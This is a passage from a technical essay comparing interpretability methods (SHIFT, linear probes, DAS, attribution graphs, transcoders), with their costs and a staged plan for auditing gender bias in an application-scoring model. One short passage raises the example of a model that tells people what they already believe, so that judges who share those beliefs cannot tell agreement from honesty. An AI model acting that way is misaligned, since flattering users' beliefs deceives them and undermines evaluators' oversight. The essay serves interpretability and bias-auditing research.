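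The task may also be too easy to show that SHIFT is needed. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a critique of the experiment, deleted gendered words from the biased biographies and trained a probe on a model's word embeddings, averaged over each text. The probe reached 92.7% on unbiased data. The embeddings came from a different model, and Pythia's worked less well, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the table. It still shows that someone who already suspects that a probe relies on gender can remove most of the bias with a list of words.

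Marks accepts that the result makes him less confident that SHIFT will work on harder problems. He still maintains that it meets a real need, because some unwanted signals can't be removed by deleting words, and no labelled examples separate them from the wanted signal. His example is a model that tells people what they already believe. If the people judging its answers share those beliefs, their approval can't be used to tell whether the model is being honest or just agreeing with them. SHIFT has not been tested on such a case.

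More recent work suggests that researchers can use features to separate a bias from the knowledge it draws on. Shan and Mueller, in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, reduced stereotypes about race, gender and profession in Gemma-2-9B by removing selected features. The model could still recognise the demographic group associated with a name. A probe for gender would not show whether the model uses the information to stereotype or to recognise the group.

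SHIFT is evidence for features, though, not for the connections between them. Marks and colleagues chose the features by their estimated effect on the classifier, judged them by the texts and words associated with them, and removed them individually. None of these steps used the connections in the graph, so the accuracies would have been the same without them.

### Intervening along a probe's direction

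There is a cheaper way to find out whether a model uses what a probe reads. A trained probe already supplies a direction w, and a researcher can intervene on it without training a dictionary. If ŵ is w rescaled to length 1, removing the direction gives

x′ = x − (ŵ·x)ŵ

and replacing its value with the one from another prompt gives

x′ = x + (ŵ·x_patch − ŵ·x)ŵ

Suppose the model's activation has a value of 3 along a sentiment direction on a favourable review and −2 on an unfavourable one. Replacing the first value with the second subtracts 5 along that direction and leaves the activation unchanged in every direction at right angles to it. If the model then continues the favourable review as though it were unfavourable, the sentiment direction carries information the model uses.

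Either outcome can mislead. If the model's answer stays the same, the model may also hold the information elsewhere. If the answer changes, the direction may have been tracking something that only happens to correlate with the property.

Bhalla and colleagues measured how well such interventions make a model mention a topic. They trained probes for ten topics, such as coffee, chess and snow, on a total of 200 pairs of sentences, and every probe reached 100% accuracy on test data. They then added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations and checked whether the model's text mentioned the topic. Despite their accuracy, the probes needed larger changes to the activations than the most successful methods did. Bhalla and colleagues think this is often because the probes had learned accidental patterns in the training sentences.

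SAE features had the same problem, which the researchers blame mainly on inaccurate labels. A feature labelled as referring to coffee was sometimes actually about beans, so amplifying it did not reliably produce the word "coffee". The comparison also put SAEs at a disadvantage, because the autoencoder's reconstruction error changed the activation in addition to the intended edit. Adding the stored error back, as Marks and colleagues do, would remove that extra change.

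The logit lens and the tuned lens, which translate activations into scores for words in the vocabulary, usually gave the best results. They succeeded in roughly 50% and 60% of cases, counting only outputs about as coherent as the unaltered model's. These methods suit topics that correspond to a word, but there is no obvious way to apply them to a concept like "write in French". On Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary trained with labels was also competitive.

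### Searching for a causal direction

If a probe's direction is a poor place to intervene because training rewarded it only for prediction, the obvious alternative is to train a direction for intervention. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, does this. The researcher first proposes a variable that the model might compute, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and says what the model should answer if that variable took a different value. DAS then looks for one or more directions r₁, r₂, … at right angles to one another, and swaps the values along them between two prompts:

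x′ = x + Σⱼ (rⱼ·x_patch − rⱼ·x)rⱼ

Training adjusts the directions, but not the model, so that the swap produces the predicted answer as often as possible. Suppose the original prompt is "The boys near the teacher" and the new values come from "The girl near the cars". Swapping the plural variable should change "have" to "has" without changing anything about boys and teachers.

*MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared methods for locating a proposed variable in an activation. It used four kinds of task: completing a sentence with the right name, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The benchmark scores a method by intervening on the variable where the method located it and checking whether the model's answer changes as expected. DAS did best, and SAE features did no better than the individual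 numbers in the activation.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition based on the benchmark, methods that used non-linear maps to find the variables improved substantially on these results. As with probes, though, a flexible enough map may itself compute some of what the researcher then credits to the model.

The comparison measures something SAEs were not trained for. DAS receives the name of the variable and examples of the correct effect, while an SAE receives neither, and DAS's training objective closely resembles the benchmark's score. The result is good evidence that a researcher with a definite hypothesis should try a supervised search first, but it doesn't show which method would be more useful without one.

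The benchmark also has a section on circuits, which tests whether methods can find the important connections between parts of a model. To avoid depending on one threshold, it measures faithfulness f at many circuit sizes and combines the results in two ways:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

where Cₖ is the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's connections. A high CPR means that the circuits perform the task well, and a CMD near zero means that they behave like the full model. This separates two aims that a single faithfulness score confuses. A circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, like the one for garden-path sentences, would raise CPR but also worsen CMD. Methods that use gradients, or that learn which connections to keep, performed best. But the units in these circuits are typically attention heads and whole MLPs, so the results don't show how well anyone can find connections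 between SAE features.

### Which questions each method can answer

The methods differ in what they can establish and in what the researcher must know at the start.

| Method | Is the information there? | Does the model use it? | Through which steps? | Must someone name it first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | Yes, if it can be decoded | No answer | No answer | Yes |
| SAE probe | Yes, but it may miss what the features leave out | No answer | No answer | Yes, though the features may reveal a flaw in the data |
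| Intervention along a probe's direction | Yes | Yes, if the answer changes and controls rule out other causes | No answer | Yes |
| DAS | Yes, at the location tested | Yes, if the effect holds on new prompts | Only steps that the researcher proposes and tests | Yes |
| Removing SAE features, as in SHIFT | Only for the features found | Yes, for the behaviour tested | No answer | No, but a person has to interpret the features |
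| Intervening on connections between features | Only for the features found | Yes, for the behaviour tested | Yes, for the routes tested | No, but a person has to interpret the features |

The methods in the lower rows can be combined with the ones above them. For example, someone who finds an unexpected gender feature in a circuit can train a probe to measure how reliably the model represents gender, then use DAS to look for a better direction to intervene on.

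A feature circuit is most useful when it reveals steps in the model's computation that nobody would have thought to propose. Marks and colleagues sorted a large collection of text into groups of similar predictions, without choosing the behaviours themselves, and examined the circuits that Pythia-70M used for these groups. In one group, the model continued sequences such as "Chapter 1, Chapter 2, Chapter 3". The circuit for this apparently single skill contained two kinds of feature. Some detect that a particular item, such as "A3", appeared earlier and copy its number when "A" appears again. Others turn a number into the next one. Together they turn an earlier "A3" into a prediction of "A4". A probe for "the text is a numbered list" could be perfectly accurate without revealing this division.

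Marks and colleagues inferred the combination from the features and the graph, and describe the evaluation of these automatically found circuits as an open problem. There is still no comparison that tests whether the connections add anything to a list of features, and the biography classifier would be suitable for one. A researcher could cut only the connections through which Gemma's gender features influence the choice of profession, instead of setting those features to zero, so that they could still affect other parts of the model. If this removed the bias while keeping profession accuracy well above the 76.0% that SHIFT achieved before retraining, the connections would have added something that a list of features could not.

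## How much computation and labour it takes

Most of the computation behind a feature circuit goes into training the dictionaries. Building a graph afterwards takes much less computation, but reading it takes a skilled person hours. A linear probe needs no dictionary, so most of the work is labelling examples.

### Training the dictionaries

Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M, each on about 2 billion tokens. One covers the embeddings, and three cover each of the six layers (attention, MLP and residual stream). An SAE stores two vectors per feature, one for detecting it and one for writing it back. With 32,768 features and vectors of 512 numbers, each SAE has about 34 million parameters. Together, the 19 SAEs have about 640 million, nine times as many as the model.

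Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the whole set needs about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, could do this in about four hours at half its peak speed.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) need far more, because each feature stores a separate output vector for every layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues give rough estimates for two of Google's open models:

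| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Operations | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| Time on one H100 at half its peak speed | 210 hours | 3,844 hours |

Simple arithmetic reproduces the smaller estimate. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers. Each feature needs one input vector and, on average, about 13 output vectors, so 2 million features need 2 million × 14 × 2,304, or about 65 billion, parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, a billion tokens take 3.9 × 10²⁰ operations. The larger model takes 18 times as much computation because the number of features, the number of tokens, the length of each vector and the number of vectors per feature all increase.

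If an H100 costs $3 an hour, the two runs cost about $630 and $11,500. Each price covers one successful run, but a team new to the method should expect several failed ones too. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found in their joint replication that two of the common designs need careful tuning, and that poor settings can leave many features that never fire.

Memory can be a harder limit than time. The joint replication kept the parameters in 16-bit precision, but training became unstable unless the optimiser's running averages were mostly in 32-bit. With two such averages per parameter, 65 billion parameters take up about 650 GB, slightly more than eight 80 GB GPUs can hold. Storage is also a problem, because saving the activations of all layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model for a billion tokens takes more than 130 TB. The main reason to save so many is to shuffle the training tokens,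 and Ameisen and colleagues got much worse results when they didn't. In the joint replication, however, skipping the shuffle made training less stable but barely affected the final dictionary, so most groups can probably manage with a small buffer that they refill as they go.

Per-layer transcoders store two vectors per feature, compared with 14 for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), so training the same number of features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 30 hours. But Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs were at least as good for the same amount of computation, because they need fewer features to reach a given quality.

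That comparison assumes that the resulting graphs are equally trustworthy. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a toy model whose true steps are known, and shows that a CLT can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps that gives the same answers. Common sparsity penalties encourage this. Preliminary evidence from real language models also suggests that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour. Researchers therefore still need to test connections when they use a CLT, even though it takes more computation.

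### Computing a graph

Building an attribution graph takes one backward pass per target node. With about 100 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has about 2,000 active features and needs about 2,000 passes. At 50 passes a second, that would take 40 seconds. A 200-token prompt needs ten times as many passes, each through a text ten times as long, and the number of possible connections rises from 4 million to 400 million.

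Ameisen and colleagues save time on long prompts by starting from the output and computing inputs only for the most influential features found so far. Even with a trained dictionary, they limited one evaluation to 260 prompts because of the computation needed to generate graphs.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that makes these tests practical on ordinary hardware. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they describe, so the library keeps most of their weights on disk and loads them when needed. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. The free GPUs in Google Colab have enough memory for Gemma-2-2B.

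Interventions add little computation. Testing six groups of features at five strengths over four ranges of layers takes 120 runs of the model, far fewer than building the graph took.

### Reading the graph

By default, pruning keeps about one in ten nodes and about one in 500 connections. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and a person has to find the explanation in it.

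Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, though validation can take longer. Anthropic gives a similar figure of "a few hours of human effort" for prompts of only tens of words.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every attempt took one to two hours, explaining one prompt would take about four to eight hours, not counting validation. The true figure may be lower, since a researcher can abandon an unpromising graph early.

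Other groups may not reach the same success rate. Lindsey and colleagues say the rate is difficult to quantify, and they judged for themselves which results were "satisfying". They also built the tools, so someone who is still learning the interface and has a smaller public dictionary will probably do worse. Even a successful graph captures only a small part of the model's computation on that prompt.

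Inspecting features takes less time when the question is narrow. To remove a gender bias from two classifiers with the SHIFT method, Marks and colleagues inspected 113 features and did not need to explain how they affect one another. At two minutes per feature, that is less than four hours.

### The cost of a probe

A probe for Gemma-2-2B might use 1,000 labelled texts of 50 tokens each. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2.6 × 10¹⁴ in total. On the H100 in the estimates above, this takes half a second, though loading the model takes longer. A laptop can then fit the logistic regression in seconds.

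Most of the time spent on a probe goes into labelling texts. At ten seconds each, 1,000 labels take almost three hours, about as long as reading one or two graphs. The probe can then score any number of new texts with very little extra work. Each graph applies to only one prompt, so to support a claim about a whole behaviour, a researcher has to read graphs for many prompts and work out what they have in common.

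A probe takes little work only if somebody knows what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the difficulty of guessing a mechanism multiplies the work of testing each guess. If each test takes three hours, three wrong guesses take longer than the upper estimate of eight hours for explaining one prompt. They expect that finding the hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, especially in more capable models, and that simpler tools such as probes can often do the testing afterwards.

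### Dictionaries and software that already exist

Researchers who work on a popular open model can usually skip the training. Anthropic released the circuit-tracer library and a browser interface on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionaries and graphs (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Users can trace a prompt, label and share the resulting graph, and test it by changing feature strengths.

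Hanna and colleagues used the library to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2-2B. Before the intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. They multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original value. "Sacramento" then became the most likely answer at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%. The software makes such a test easy to run, but these are extreme changes to the features' strength.

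Google's *Gemma Scope* provides dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, and Gemma Scope 2 provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 family. Neuronpedia hosts many other dictionaries, and its *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs that also split attention into features. The table shows the coverage listed in mid-2026.

| Resource | Models | What a researcher can do with it |
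|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, from Google | Gemma 2; Gemma 3 | Intervene on features; trace connections |
| *circuit-tracer* | Gemma 2 2B; Llama 3.2 1B; Qwen3 0.6B to 14B; GPT-OSS 20B; Gemma 3 270M to 27B | Build attribution graphs and test them |
| Dictionaries hosted by Neuronpedia | Includes Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.3 70B | Look up and intervene on features |
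| Graphs with interpretable attention, from Neuronpedia | Qwen3 1.7B | Trace attention as well as MLPs |

The newest and largest models in the table mostly have SAEs. An SAE at a single layer is enough to intervene on features, but testing connections between them requires dictionaries at several layers, and circuit-tracer requires a transcoder for every MLP. For models without these dictionaries, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* points to a training library from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, that works with limited GPU capacity.

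All of these are open-weight models. Outside researchers can't read the activations of a model available only through an API, so they can't train even a probe on it. A dictionary may also fit poorly if someone has fine-tuned the model since the dictionary was trained. Researchers should measure a dictionary's reconstruction error on their own prompts before relying on it.

### Automating the reading

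Labelling features is the most automated part of the work. Neuronpedia shows feature descriptions written by language models, but Hanna and colleagues note that researchers still disagree on how to evaluate them. They call labelling and grouping a graph's features "highly manual".

A pipeline called probe prompting automates much of this work for short factual prompts on Gemma-2-2B. Despite the name, it does not train classifiers. It has four steps:

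1. A language model proposes the concepts in a prompt, such as "Dallas" and "Texas", and a person approves the list.
2. The pipeline writes a new sentence for each concept, for example "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas."
3. It records where each feature fires across these sentences.
4. Fixed rules turn the pattern into a label and group features that have the same label. A feature that fires consistently on "is" just before "Austin" becomes "Say (Austin)".

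On five prompts, the selected features had an average replacement score of 0.54, compared with 0.70 for the whole graph. Influence through error nodes lowers this score, and the features left out count as errors here. The score depends only on which features the pipeline keeps, so labelling or grouping the same features differently would not change it.

The features in each group also fired on the same words more consistently than features in groups formed by standard clustering. But the pipeline forms its groups using the words on which features fire, so some of this advantage follows from the method itself.

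When the prompt changed from Dallas to Oakland, about 64% of the features carried over. The share was 80% to 92% in early layers and at most about 50% in late layers. On a French prompt, the pipeline produced no valid groups until its developer added French test sentences and made some corrections by hand. People still have to approve the concepts and adjust the rules for new kinds of text. They also have to run the interventions, since the reported evaluation didn't include any.

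The joint replication listed further automation as an open problem in 2025. The question is whether language-model agents could propose a mechanism, design probes and interventions to test it, and revise it after seeing the results. The replication also proposed timing researchers from when they first see a behaviour to when they have a correct, validated explanation. This would allow a fair comparison between an agent, a person with a graph and a person with only prompts and probes. The hours quoted above are practitioners' impressions and do not come from such a comparison.

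### A plan in stages

Each kind of evidence takes more computation and labour than the one before, so it makes sense to start with the test that takes the least and continue only if it leaves the question open. Suppose a company uses an open model to score job applications and wants to know whether the applicant's gender affects the score. It should first change only the names and pronouns and check whether the scores change. If they do, it can look inside the model.

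1. **Train a probe.** The company labels several hundred applications, trains a probe for gender, and compares it with a probe trained on random labels. If it only wants to detect whether the information is present, it can stop here. If the probe fails at every layer and position, the company has no direction to intervene on and should go straight to features.
2. **Intervene on the probe's direction.** Next it swaps the value along that direction between applications that differ only in gender, and makes equally large changes along random directions for comparison. If the scores shift consistently on new applications and the random changes have little effect, the model uses the information. The company can stop unless it needs to know how. If nothing shifts, the probe may have found the wrong direction.
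3. **Intervene on features.** If a public dictionary exists, the company ranks the features by their estimated effect, reads the top 50 or so, and removes those related to gender. As a control, it removes equally active features that have nothing to do with gender. If the bias disappears and the scores remain useful, it can stop. It should also stop if swapping all the features has much less effect than swapping the whole activation, because the dictionary then misses most of what matters.
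4. **Intervene on connections.** This is worth doing only if the route matters. For example, the model may also write a summary of each application and need the gender features to choose the right pronouns. The company would then want to cut only their influence on the score. It should write down the expected effect of each cut in advance, and stop when the predictions hold on new applications and cutting other connections of similar strength does not have the same effect.

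The last stage also needs a limit on failed attempts. If a quarter of prompts yield an explanation and attempts are independent, the chance of eight failures in a row is 0.75⁸, or about 10%. After eight failures, which take perhaps 8 to 16 hours, the method is probably a poor fit for the behaviour. Prompts about the same behaviour often fail for the same reason, such as an error node that blocks the same step, so three or four failures with a shared cause may be enough to conclude this.

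Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, so failing to find a problem before the attempts run out is only weak evidence that none exists. If changing the names changes the scores, the company has a problem to fix even if no graph shows how the names affect the scores.
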